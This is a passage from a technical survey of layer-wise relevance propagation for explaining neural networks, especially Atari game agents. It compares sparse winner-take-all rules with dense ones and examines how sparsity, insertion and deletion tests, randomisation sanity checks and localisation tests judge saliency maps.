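| 1 | 3.76 | 2.82 | 1.88 | −0.47 |
| 10 | 3.59 | 2.69 | 1.80 | −0.08 |
| Limit as γ grows (z+ rule) | 3.56 | 2.67 | 1.78 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 8 apart from rounding. The positive messages are always in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2, so the gamma rule never moves towards a single winner, and the largest message even shrinks as γ rises. The rule's main benefit is stability. When the fourth contribution was −8.9, the signed rule produced messages in the hundreds. With γ = 1, the messages are 7.03, 5.27, 3.52 and −7.82, which are much smaller but still show the strong opposition.

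### Different rules at different depths

An LRP method can use different rules in different layers. LRP-argmax is one such composite, with dense rules above and below its winner-take-all steps. For the image classifier VGG16, Bhati and colleagues describe a dense composite that uses the signed rule at the output, the epsilon rule in the higher layers and the gamma rule in the lower ones. (The formula they label gamma is actually the z+ rule, the limit in the last row of the table.) One reason to switch rules is that the signed rule tends to produce noisy maps when it is used in every layer of a deep network.

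At the pixels, this composite uses a rule that takes into account the lowest and highest values a pixel can have, *l* and *h*. Writing *w*<sup>−</sup> for the weight with positive values set to zero, it divides relevance in proportion to:

$$x_j w_{jk} - l_j w_{jk}^+ - h_j w_{jk}^-$$

The pixel rule gives a pixel credit for being brighter than the minimum if its weight is positive, and for being darker than the maximum if its weight is negative. Suppose pixels range from 0 to 1 and a black pixel has a weight of −3. The z+ rule gives it nothing, because 0 × −3 is zero. The pixel rule gives it a share proportional to 3, because a white pixel would have lowered the sum by 3.

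This could help with the dark gaps that the last step of LRP-argmax can never mark. An agent that steers into an empty lane relies on the lane being empty, and the pixel rule could show that. It would probably also mark a lot of black background irrelevant to the decision, making the map less clean.

Another option for the lowest layers is a flat rule, which divides relevance equally among all of a unit's inputs, regardless of how much each contributed. The map gets coarser as more layers use this rule, showing the general area of a cat instead of the pattern of its fur.

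A composite conserves relevance only if all its rules do, and a single layer with the epsilon rule is enough to lose some. Choosing the rules is a harder problem. Four options for each of the Atari network's five layers give 1,024 composites, not counting different values of ε and γ.

*EVO-LRP* (2025) automates this kind of tuning with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method that tries a batch of settings and concentrates the next batch around the best ones. The search requires only a score for each setting. The score can measure faithfulness, stability under small random changes to the input, or sparseness, and the search can optimize two of these at once. Optimizing sparseness alone would be unwise, because a map with one arbitrary bright pixel is maximally sparse. The faithfulness score is also limited, because it is the absolute value of a correlation and so would not change if every sign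 in a map were reversed.

Another scheme, Selective LRP, combines relevance with gradients to get clearer maps that distinguish better between classes. Jung, Han and Choi introduced it for images in *SLRP* (2021), and the same group applied it to text in *Explaining CNN and RNN Using Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2021). Huber and colleagues' 2019 paper also has "Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation" in its title, but its method, LRP-argmax, is different, so results for Selective LRP are not evidence about LRP-argmax.

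### Following chosen channels

A map can also be selective about features instead of pixels. In a convolutional network, each channel responds to a particular pattern, and a method can restrict the backward pass to the channels someone wants to examine. Concept Relevance Propagation, an extension of LRP, works this way. At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of the selected channels *C* and sets the rest to zero:

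$$R_k' = \begin{cases} R_k & \text{if unit } k \text{ belongs to a channel in } C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The pass can keep the relevance of a single channel at a chosen layer and then continue with a dense rule. Suppose three channels hold relevances of 5, 2 and 1. If the rules below that layer conserve relevance, the three channels' maps sum to 5, 2 and 1. Adding the maps pixel by pixel gives the full map, because the pass treats each channel's relevance separately below the chosen layer. A viewer can therefore look at one feature at a time and still recover the others, whereas the winner-take-all rule permanently discards the losers.

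Someone still has to choose which layer and channels to look at. The third convolutional layer of the Atari network has 64 channels, so a complete explanation would need 64 maps, far too many for a beginner. Showing only the most relevant channels again requires a cut-off like the ones above. A single channel's map need not be sparse either, since a channel that detects aliens may respond to every alien on the screen. The map also helps only viewers who know what the channel responds to, which is hard to determine when it responds to several unrelated things.

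## How can sparsity and fidelity be measured fairly?

The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of pixels that hold any relevance. For the four-input unit, the winner-take-all rule assigns relevance to one input and the z+ rule assigns it to three. But this measure counts a pixel with a millionth of the relevance the same as the brightest one. The Gini index and entropy both account for how much relevance each pixel holds.

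The Gini index is best known as a measure of income inequality. Sort the relevances of *n* pixels from smallest to largest and write *R*<sub>(i)</sub> for the one in place *i*:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\,R_{(i)}}{n \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{(i)}}$$

The index is 0 when all pixels have equal relevance and approaches 1 when one pixel out of very many has all the relevance. With only four inputs, the maximum is 0.75. The winner-take-all rule reaches this maximum, and the z+ rule scores 0.36.

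Entropy, used earlier to measure how relevance spreads over paths, can also measure how it spreads over pixels if each path's share is replaced by each pixel's share of the total relevance. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy for the four-input unit is 0 bits under the winner-take-all rule and 1.53 bits under the z+ rule, the same as for about 2.9 equally bright inputs. A sparse map has low entropy and a high Gini index.

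The measures can disagree about a whole screen of 7,056 pixels:

| Map | Pixels with relevance | Gini index | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 equal pixels, the rest blank | 42 | 0.994 | 5.39 |
| 42 equal pixels hold 99%, the rest share 1% | 7,056 | 0.984 | 5.55 |
| 420 equal pixels, the rest blank | 420 | 0.940 | 8.71 |
| All pixels equal | 7,056 | 0 | 12.78 |
| Completely blank | 0 | undefined | undefined |

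The first two maps look almost identical, but by the count the second is completely dense. The blank map has the best possible count, but the other two measures are undefined for it because they divide by a total of zero. Huber and colleagues' dueling rule produces a blank map when both branches contribute negatively, so an average over many screens should come with the number of blank maps it leaves out.

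The Gini index also depends on how much empty background there is. Adding a black border that doubles the number of pixels would raise the index of the 420-pixel map from 0.94 to 0.97 but leave its entropy unchanged. A comparison of two rules should therefore use the same screens for both.

None of these three measures depends on pixel positions, so randomly shuffling a map's pixels would leave all of them unchanged. They therefore can't show whether the map marks the right pixels. They also don't measure readability, because 42 pixels that outline an alien score the same as 42 scattered dots.

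### Deletion and insertion curves

Most fidelity tests change the image and record how the output changes. A deletion test replaces the pixels step by step, starting with those the map ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. The area under the output curve summarizes each test, and should be low for deletion and high for insertion. Arras and colleagues suggest two reference curves, one from a random order, which corresponds to an uninformative map, and one from the best order that a brute-force search can find.

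Insertion and deletion can favour different maps. Suppose an output is max(*a*, *b*) + *c*, with *a* = *b* = 4 and *c* = 3, and two maps each mark one pixel, the first *a* and the second *c*. If all pixels start at zero, inserting *a* raises the output to 4 and inserting *c* raises it to 3, so insertion favours the first map. If we start from the full input and set one pixel to zero, deleting *a* leaves the output at 7 because *b* is still 4, while deleting *c* lowers it to 4, so deletion favours the second map.

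| Marked pixel | Output with only that pixel | Output without that pixel |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 4 | 7 |
| *c* | 3 | 4 |

The map that marks *a* scores better on insertion, because *a* alone supplies 4 of the 7, but the map that marks *c* scores better on deletion, because removing *a* changes nothing as long as *b* is there.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that this is a general problem. Two of the measures they examine, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, correspond to the two columns of the table and can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They conclude that the choice of measure is not neutral and should depend partly on what the explanation is meant to show. Insertion is the natural test of whether a sparse map's marked pixels are enough to produce most of the output, and deletion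 is the natural test of whether the output depends on them.

### The design of the Atari benchmark

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) adapted the insertion test to game-playing agents. They compared five methods that make a map by altering parts of the screen and measuring the change in the output. None of the five is a form of LRP. The agents were DQNs without the dueling extension, trained on MsPacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Each test used 1,000 screens per game.

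The test begins with a fully covered screen and uncovers 84 of the 7,056 pixels at each step, so it takes 84 steps to reach the original. After each step, it records the output for the action the agent chose on the original screen. Huber and colleagues left out the deletion test because it is too similar to the way their five methods create maps. That reason doesn't apply to LRP, so a comparison of LRP rules could use both tests.

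The covered pixels are either black or random. Black is close to the background colour of most Atari games, so covering an object with it in effect deletes the object. Two scores are needed because a Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. The Q-value is used to score the state's value, and the advantage is used to score the action. The distinction matters for features such as the points display, which helps a lot in estimating the state's value but little in choosing which way to move.

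In Pacman, some screens had Q-values around 1 and others around 50, so a plain average of the curves would mostly reflect the high ones. Rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1 made the results even more erratic, because the agents sometimes assigned a higher Q-value to a fully covered screen than to the original. If the covered screen has a Q-value of 8 and the original has 5, this scaling divides by −3 and turns the curve upside down. Huber and colleagues instead divided the Q-values by the original screen's Q-value and left the advantages unscaled.

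The choice of fill had a large effect. One of the five methods, Occlusion Sensitivity, slides a small patch across the screen and records how the output changes. These are its average areas for Pacman's Q-values, with higher being better:

| Map | Black fill in the test | Random fill in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
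| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each version does far better than a random map with one fill and worse with the other, so a benchmark with only one fill could have made either version look better, depending on the fill. The areas also varied a lot between screens, with standard deviations above 3 for the two highest averages.

### Most of a sparse map's ranking is arbitrary

Suppose a map assigns nonzero relevance to 420 of the 7,056 pixels. The insertion test adds these pixels in its first five steps. The other 6,636 all have zero relevance, so their order in the remaining 79 steps depends on how the sorting routine breaks ties.

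This can give the same map considerably different scores. Suppose the output rises evenly to 60% of its original value over the first five steps, and the remaining 40% depends on 420 pixels that are blank in the map. If the sorting routine happens to place those pixels next, the output reaches 100% after ten steps and the area is 0.95. If it places them last, the output stays at 60% until step 79 and the area is 0.59.

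Some sorting routines keep tied pixels in storage order, usually row by row. A points display at the edge of the screen would then appear either right after the marked pixels or at the end, depending on whether the code works from the top or the bottom. Black fill reduces the problem because uncovering a black background pixel changes nothing, so only the order of the visible objects matters. With random fill, every pixel can affect the result.

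A dense map has an advantage in the later steps because it ranks many more pixels, even if their relevances are tiny. Part of this advantage is fair, since a sparse map that leaves out pixels the network used should score worse. But the area under the full curve doesn't show whether a sparse map scored worse because it marked the wrong pixels or because it left the rest unranked.

The easiest remedy is to score only the early steps. *Saliency-R1* (2026) reports results after changing 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels, and *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) includes results for the top 10% and 20%. On an Atari screen, 5% is 353 pixels and 10% is 706, so a map with 420 marked pixels can rank every pixel in the 5% set but not in the larger ones. Scoring should therefore stop at the number of pixels marked by the sparsest map in the comparison.

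Comparing maps with the same number of pixels is also useful. One would uncover the 420 pixels that the winner-take-all rule marks, then the 420 brightest pixels of a z+ map, and see which set brings the output closer to its original value. This would test whether following winners finds better pixels than thresholding the z+ map. The result could differ at 84 or 168 pixels, so the comparison should cover more than one number of pixels.

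Anyone who needs the full curve can break the ties at random many times and report the average and the spread. Huber and colleagues did a simple version of this in the Atari benchmark. LIME, one of the benchmark's methods, gives every pixel in a segment of the screen the same relevance, so they randomised the order within each segment.

Another option is to leave out pixels that can't carry information. *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification* (2025) changes only the ink in images of handwriting and compares each curve with one from a random order. An Atari test could similarly rank only the visible objects, but it would miss an empty gap that the agent relied on.

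Running the test in reverse doesn't solve the problem. *MambaLIFT* (2026) deletes pixels both from most to least relevant and from least to most, and a good map should produce a large difference between the two curves. For the 420-pixel map, the reversed order begins with 79 arbitrary steps. Removing all the unmarked pixels at once requires no order and produces the same screen as the fifth step of the insertion test.

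### Partly covered screens are unnatural inputs

An Atari agent never sees a black screen with 420 visible pixels during training. Its output for such a screen may depend more on how unfamiliar the screen is than on which pixels are visible. The benchmark's results suggest this happens. Each scaled Q-value curve ends at 1, so an average area of 3.08 probably means that the agent gave many partly covered screens much higher Q-values than the original. These high values improve the map's score on the insertion test.

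*AttributionLab* (2023) measured the effect in a controlled setting where the correct attribution was known. When the test filled pixels with values the network had not seen in training, its ranking of attribution methods agreed much less with the true ranking.

An older remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training image and trains a new network on the result. Because the new network was trained on images with gaps, a drop in accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels carried information. But the test measures a different network from the one the map explains. A retrained game-playing agent might even learn another strategy.

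The shape of the removed region can also reveal the image's class. If a map traces a spaceship neatly and the test blacks out exactly those pixels, the hole still has the shape of a spaceship. ROAD, a later method, fills the holes with estimated values instead of retraining the model, but *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) argues that ROAD doesn't fully remove the pixels.

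Recent work mostly tries to make the altered images look more natural. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces 1.8% of the pixels at each step with pixels from a heavily blurred copy of the image. *MambaLIFT* fills removed pixels with the image's mean colour in its main test, then repeats the test with a blurred copy to check that the result doesn't depend on the fill. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input without the content being tested, and deletes the same amount of content at random for comparison.

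These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) still considers fidelity measures too fragile to give trustworthy rankings of attribution methods. Blurring may also work less well for Atari games than for photographs, because a blurred ball is a grey smudge that the game never shows. A game emulator might work better, since it could in principle draw the same scene without one of the aliens.

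### Replacing the network's weights with random ones

A map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces images much like some saliency maps. They propose replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and comparing the maps before and after. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned.

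The cascading version of the check randomises the weights one layer at a time, starting at the output layer, until no learned weights remain. Another version randomises a single layer and leaves the others intact. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, since a map that explains what a network learned should change when the labels no longer match the images.

They used three kinds of similarity score. Spearman correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) compares the directions of edges. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two maps *A* and *B* within small windows and averages the results:

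$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B)\,(k_2 + 2\,v_{AB})}{(k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2)\,(k_2 + v_A + v_B)}$$

Here *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub> are the mean relevances in the window, *v*<sub>A</sub> and *v*<sub>B</sub> are the variances, *v*<sub>AB</sub> is the covariance between the maps, and *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> are small constants.

If a window is blank in both maps, the means, variances and covariance are all zero. Only the constants remain in the SSIM formula, so the score is exactly 1, the highest possible. If two unrelated maps are each blank in 90% of their windows, both will be blank in about 81% of the windows, and their average similarity will be about 0.81 even if the remaining windows score close to zero. Huber and colleagues ran the cascading check on LRP-argmax with 1,000 Pacman screens and attributed the relatively high SSIM values to "intersecting zeros".

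Calibration may not reveal this. In the Atari benchmark, Huber and colleagues adjusted the settings of all three scores until pairs of random maps had an average similarity below 0.04. But those random maps had relevance almost everywhere, so a sparse rule needs a comparison with random maps that have just as many blank pixels.

Spearman correlation is less vulnerable, because two maps that mark unrelated pixels have a correlation near zero however many blanks they share. But the z+ rule, when applied at the pixels, never marks the screen's black background, whatever the weights, so the maps before and after randomisation leave the same areas blank. Adebayo and colleagues saw a similar effect with handwritten digits on a black background, where the digit stayed visible in some methods' maps even when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

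Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization check to rank methods, mainly because noise scores well on it. If a method returned new random noise each time, the covariance in the SSIM formula would be about zero and the similarity very low, so a useless method would get one of the best scores.

They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, nothing above them can respond to it, so the pixel should remain irrelevant. Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues' formula implies that if one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights give the less active group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time.

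This argument applies to the Atari network, where LRP-argmax follows the same routes through the convolutional layers even after the fully connected layers have been randomised. Some similarity between the maps at that stage therefore doesn't prove that the method is faulty, although a map that didn't change at all would be worrying.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the check should be used only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomising the weights affects the map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

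*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two revisions meant to fix the check. One averages over samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other replaces the similarity scores with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes after all the weights are randomised. This avoids the problem of shared zeros, but it may create another problem for LRP-argmax, which limits a map's complexity whatever the weights are.

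### Does the relevance fall on the right object?

Another group of tests compares the map with the position of an object, without changing the image or the network. In the pointing game, a map passes if its brightest pixel lies on the object. Other tests draw a region around the bright pixels and calculate intersection over union, which is the area shared by the region and the object divided by the total area they cover.

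The pointing game and intersection over union treat sparse maps very differently. Suppose an object covers 500 pixels and a map marks 42 of them and nothing else. The map passes the pointing game, but its intersection over union is only 42/500, or 8.4%. Arras and colleagues point out that intersection over union favours maps that cover the whole object, although a network may need only part of it. Objects in photographs are often near the middle, so a method that always points to the centre does quite well in the pointing game.

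Localisation is indirect evidence of fidelity because it assumes that the network used the object. Arras and colleagues cite image classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or see a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. A faithful map of the sheep prediction would have to highlight the landscape. A localisation test would count that as an error, and it would give a perfect score to a map that highlighted a real animal the classifier had ignored.

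Ground-truth tests reduce this problem by controlling what the network can use. For CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues used a network that answers questions about 10,000 computer-generated images, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. The background holds no useful information, and the question determines which objects matter. About 40,000 questions concern a single object, and another 100,000 involve comparing, counting or relating several.

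They introduced two scores for this test. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls on the target. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the N brightest pixels that fall on the target, where N is the number of pixels in the target. The map with 42 marked pixels on a 500-pixel target has a mass accuracy of 100%. Its rank accuracy could be anything from 8.4% to 100%, because the other 458 of the top 500 pixels are drawn from those tied at zero. Mass accuracy is therefore safer for sparse maps, though a map that marked one arbitrary pixel of the target would also score 100%.

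Even here, the network may use evidence outside the correct object. To name the colour of the only large sphere, for example, it may have to check that the other objects are not large spheres, so a faithful map could give them some relevance.

Atari games have no ground truth of this kind. An agent's Q-value depends on rewards it expects much later, so nobody can tell from the screen which object determined it. Expert players could mark the objects they consider important, but agreement with their marks would show only that a saliency map matches human reasoning, not that it matches the agent's. A more promising approach is to choose the evidence in advance, as Brocki and Chung did when they trained a network to detect black squares. A game in which the reward depended on one known object would allow a similar test of LRP-argmax.

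## What do the tests show about sparse and dense maps?

The most direct comparison of LRP-argmax with the z+ rule is in Huber's dissertation, which shows a map from each rule for one screen each of Enduro, Space Invaders and Pacman. In Enduro, where the agent has to overtake other cars without hitting them, the z+ map marks the cars and the course of the road, while the sparse LRP-argmax map marks only the cars just ahead. In Space Invaders, both maps favour aliens on the outline of the formation, and the sparse map marks no other aliens. In Pacman, the sparse map stays close to the player.

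Huber finds these selections sensible because the agent cannot hit the aliens inside the formation and, in his view, the course of the road is unimportant in that situation. For Enduro, he also cites gradient-based maps from earlier work that marked the same area in front of the car on similar screens. But those maps explained a different agent, and his other arguments concern what a good player should look at rather than what this agent uses. Aliens the agent can't hit yet can still be relevant to its estimate of its future score, since it will earn points for them later. The z+ map may therefore be more faithful here, but three screens are too few to tell.

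### Randomising the agent's weights

In a cascading randomisation check on 1,000 Pacman screens, the LRP-argmax maps changed as more layers lost their learned weights, so the maps depend on what the agent learned. But Huber and colleagues, who ran the check, judged that the maps responded too little to the two fully connected layers to be used to distinguish between actions.

The size of the problem is hard to judge because Huber and colleagues publish the similarity scores only as curves. Their scoring also makes the check somewhat stricter than it sounds. Randomising the output layer can turn a positive output negative, which flips the sign of the whole map, so they compare the new map with both the original and its inverse and keep the higher similarity. For Spearman correlation, this means taking the absolute value, so −0.3 counts as 0.3. Unrelated maps have correlations scattered around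 zero, so their average score ends up slightly above zero.

The check covered one game and one propagation rule. Without z+ maps of the same screens, it can't show whether propagating relevance only through the winners made the maps more or less responsive to the upper layers. It also replaced weights instead of computing the map for another action, so it is only indirect evidence for the conclusion about actions.

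Similar maps for different actions may be partly correct. Every action's Q-value includes the value of the overall situation, so faithful maps of two nearly equal Q-values would look much the same. The part that distinguishes the actions is small, and it reaches the pixels only if the propagation rule preserves it.

### Why positive relevance forgets the output

The z+ rule is bad at preserving such differences. Sixt and colleagues explain why by writing each layer's backward step as a matrix *Z*, whose entries are the shares that units pass down. The step through several layers is the product of their matrices. Under the z+ rule no entry is negative, and Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, under conditions that fully connected layers meet. A rank-1 matrix is a column *c* times a row *γ*<sup>T</sup>, so for any starting relevance *v*:

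$$Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v \;\approx\; (c\,\gamma^{\top})\,v \;=\; (\gamma^{\top} v)\,c$$

The bracket on the right is a single number, so changing the output the pass starts from only makes the pattern *c* brighter or darker.

For example, suppose a layer has two hidden units, A and B, that both respond to the player's ship. A also responds to an enemy on the right and is inhibited by one on the left, and B does the reverse. The ship contributes 6 to each unit, the enemy that excites the unit contributes 2, and the enemy that inhibits it contributes −2. The action "left" assigns 90 points of relevance to A and 10 to B, while "right" assigns 10 to A and 90 to B.

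| Rule | Map for "left": ship, right enemy, left enemy | Map for "right": ship, right enemy, left enemy |
|---|---|---|
| z+ | 75, 22.5, 2.5 | 75, 2.5, 22.5 |
| Signed proportional | 100, 26.7, −26.7 | 100, −26.7, 26.7 |
| Winner-take-all | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |

Under the z+ rule, three quarters of each map is the same across actions. The difference between the actions falls from 80 points at each hidden unit to 20 points at each enemy, and another layer of this kind would shrink it again. The signed rule keeps a difference of 53 points because it assigns negative relevance to the enemy that counts against an action.

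The winner-take-all rule loses the difference completely here, since the ship contributes most to both units. It would preserve the whole difference if the enemies contributed 7 and −7. A would then send all its relevance to the right enemy and B to the left one, so the maps would be 90 to 10 and 10 to 90. A winner-take-all step erases the difference unless the units have different winners, in which case it keeps all of it.

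Sixt and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the two winner-take-all steps of LRP-argmax in the Atari network, because it excludes matrices with columns that have no overlap, and two units with different winners produce such columns. The proof does describe the tendency of the two z+ steps above them, which come first in the backward pass. There, each unit of the third convolutional layer collects relevance from many hidden units, and averaging over them tends to cancel what was specific to one action.

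The z+ rule in the fully connected layers is therefore the most likely cause of the weak response. Merging paths in the convolutional layers may also contribute, but the published check doesn't separate the two causes, and Sixt and colleagues didn't test LRP-argmax.

### How strong the effect is in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested several methods on 200 ImageNet photographs with two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In one test, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. Methods affected by the convergence produced almost identical maps, with a structural similarity very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically indistinguishable.

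To trace where the information disappears, they replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two sets of random numbers and passed both down. At each layer they measured the cosine similarity between the two results:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a^{\top} b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the two patterns differ at most in brightness. The test covered 1,000 paths, with five random vectors for each of the 200 images. Every method tested reached at least 0.99, except the signed proportional rule and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference image. The alpha-beta rule converged less strongly on VGG-16 at α = 5 and β = 4.

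Of the networks tested, the one closest to the Atari agent is a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. Its median similarity under the z+ rule exceeded 0.999999, so the problem can occur in a network that isn't very deep. But the test used the z+ rule throughout, whereas LRP-argmax uses it in three of five steps.

RectGrad, which keeps only the highest-scoring units in each layer, also failed. Sixt and colleagues tested it at the recommended setting, which discards 98% of units. Their theorem doesn't explain the failure, because RectGrad's threshold makes the backward pass nonlinear, so they refer instead to an earlier analysis of guided backpropagation. The failure is still good evidence that discarding most units doesn't by itself make a map specific to an output.

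### Letting negative relevance back in

The DeepLIFT results are the clearest hint of how to prevent convergence. DeepLIFT's rule lets positive and negative relevance influence each other as they move backward through the network. When Sixt and colleagues propagated the two separately, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. They conclude that negative relevance is crucial for avoiding convergence.

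Composite rules can apply a signed rule at the top of the network, where the classes differ most directly. Sixt and colleagues tested a composite from Kohlbrenner and colleagues, which uses the signed rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the maps changed when the weights did, but mostly in the brightness of whole regions, while the detail inside each region stayed the same. The upper layers affected how much relevance a region received but had little effect on which of its pixels received it.

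The composite did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. That network averages each channel over all positions before the last layer, so the backward pass starts with the same relevance at every position. Its last convolutional layers also work on a grid of only seven by seven positions, where a few three-by-three windows soon cover the whole grid and mix the relevance again.

Like VGG-16, the Atari network has fully connected layers that read each position separately, so replacing the z+ rule with the signed rule in those two layers looks like a promising change to LRP-argmax. The winner-take-all steps could stay the same. If a unit counted against the action and had a relevance of −5, it would pass −5 to the input that did most to activate it.

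The signed rule has drawbacks, since its messages can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. Huber also prefers maps without negative relevance, because people watching them as a video have no time to weigh evidence for and against. Huber and colleagues note that maps that separate classes often have other faults, such as noise. Sixt and colleagues saw the same trade-off with the alpha-beta rule, which stopped converging at high enough settings but then produced rather noisy maps.

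Contrastive Excitation Backprop, which subtracts the evidence against a class at the last layer, also makes the maps more specific to the class. Sixt and colleagues object that it does not change the convergence in the layers below, so the maps would lose this specificity again in a network with more fully connected layers.

Noise Sensitivity, a method outside the LRP family, had a similar fault that was simpler to fix. It blurs parts of an Atari screen and records how the agent's outputs change. In the Atari benchmark, Huber and colleagues found that its maps depended little on the output layer. Its formula adds up the changes in the outputs for all actions, so they tried one that measures only the change for the chosen action. This made the maps depend far more on the output layer, while replacing the blur with black patches made hardly any difference.

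### A rival explanation from 2025

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) don't accept convergence to a single pattern as a full explanation. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, they note that guided backpropagation and RectGrad don't multiply non-negative matrices, yet behave like methods that do. They argue that all these methods gradually reconstruct the input image.

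The reasoning is easiest to follow in a network with one hidden layer and random weights. Each hidden unit's weights point in some direction in the space of images, and ReLU switches off the units whose weights point away from the current image. The ordinary gradient adds up the remaining weights with both positive and negative factors, so they largely cancel. If a method removes the negative factors, everything it adds up points at least partly towards the image. With enough units pointing in all directions, the sum points towards the image itself. In a deeper network, each layer's result resembles that layer's activations, which helps the result at the layer below match its own activations.

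This would explain why maps can look convincing even when the weights are random, and why randomising the upper layers changes them little. New random weights reconstruct the image about as well as the weights they replace.

Zheng and colleagues compared randomising weights with removing them. They kept only 0.25% of the inputs in a fully connected layer, and only the first row and column of each convolutional window. VGG-16's maps then lost much of their content, whereas randomising the weights had left them largely intact. They take this as evidence against the claim that no change in the upper layers affects such maps. The test is less decisive than it looks, because removing weights reduces the overlap between columns, which Sixt and colleagues' theorem requires.

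Binder and colleagues suggested that strongly active units keep their influence under randomisation. To test this, the backward pass was started from either the most active 10% of a layer's units or the least active 10% with nonzero activation. The two maps differed clearly when the pass started in the lower layers, but became the same when it started in the upper layers. Large activations alone therefore can't explain why maps stay similar under randomisation.

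The theory probably does not cover LRP-argmax. Zheng and colleagues require filtering to raise the total contribution, which happens when a rule removes only negative terms. If a unit has contributions of 4, 3, 2 and −1, the total is 8. The z+ rule removes the −1 and raises the total to 9, but the winner-take-all rule keeps only the 4 and so lowers the total to 4. RectGrad can also fail the requirement, although Zheng and colleagues include it. If four units have scores of 4, 3, 2 and −1 and only the top two survive, the total falls from 8 to 7.

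According to the theory, a pixel that scores highly under these methods tends to feed many active units, so deleting it disrupts the network regardless of which output is being explained. Zheng and colleagues give this as the reason the methods do well on deletion tests even though they ignore the upper layers. If they are right, a good deletion score shows that a map found influential pixels, but not that it explains this output rather than another.

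### Finding objects in photographs

One large test directly compared a method that follows winners with a dense method, though neither was LRP-argmax or the z+ rule. Mopuri and colleagues compared CNN Fixations with contrastive Excitation Backprop and three other methods on the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set. Each method had to place a box around the object. A result counted as correct if the network named the right class and the box's intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.5.

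The table gives the percentage of errors, so lower is better. The last column shows the best result among the remaining methods that ran on the unmodified network. CAM (class activation mapping) and its successor Grad-CAM weight the channels of a late convolutional layer by their importance for the class.

| Network | CNN Fixations | Contrastive Excitation Backprop | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
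| AlexNet | 65.70 | 72.31 | 65.17 (plain gradients) |
| VGG-16 | 55.22 | 64.18 | 56.51 (Grad-CAM) |
| GoogLeNet | 57.53 | 69.25 | 60.09 (CAM) |
| ResNet-101 | 54.31 | 65.94 | 48.34 (CAM) |
| DenseNet-121 | 56.72 | 64.97 | 55.37 (CAM) |

CNN Fixations beat contrastive Excitation Backprop on every network, by 7 to 12 percentage points. On VGG-16 the gap corresponds to about 4,500 photographs, far too many to be due to chance. Against the best other method, CNN Fixations won on two networks and lost on three. It lost by 6 points to CAM on ResNet-101, but by only half a point on AlexNet.

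Mopuri and colleagues emphasise consistency, and the table supports them. CNN Fixations came first or second on all five networks, while Grad-CAM was close behind on VGG-16 but had a 74% error rate on GoogLeNet. Some of this difference may come from how each map was turned into a box. Contrastive Excitation Backprop used a threshold tuned on held-out images, but CAM and Grad-CAM used the thresholds from their own papers, and a threshold that suits one network could easily be wrong for another.

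CNN Fixations produces points, so it needed no brightness threshold. It discarded isolated points before drawing the box, and kept a point only if at least 5% of all the points lay within a circle around it. The circle's radius was 9% to 11% of the image's diagonal, depending on the network. Mopuri and colleagues chose these values on the held-out set too.

This step makes sense for drawing boxes, since one stray point in a corner would stretch the box to that corner. But like STNet's grouping step, it can improve the box by deleting evidence that the network used. The table doesn't show how much of the advantage came from following winners and how much from the cleanup afterwards.

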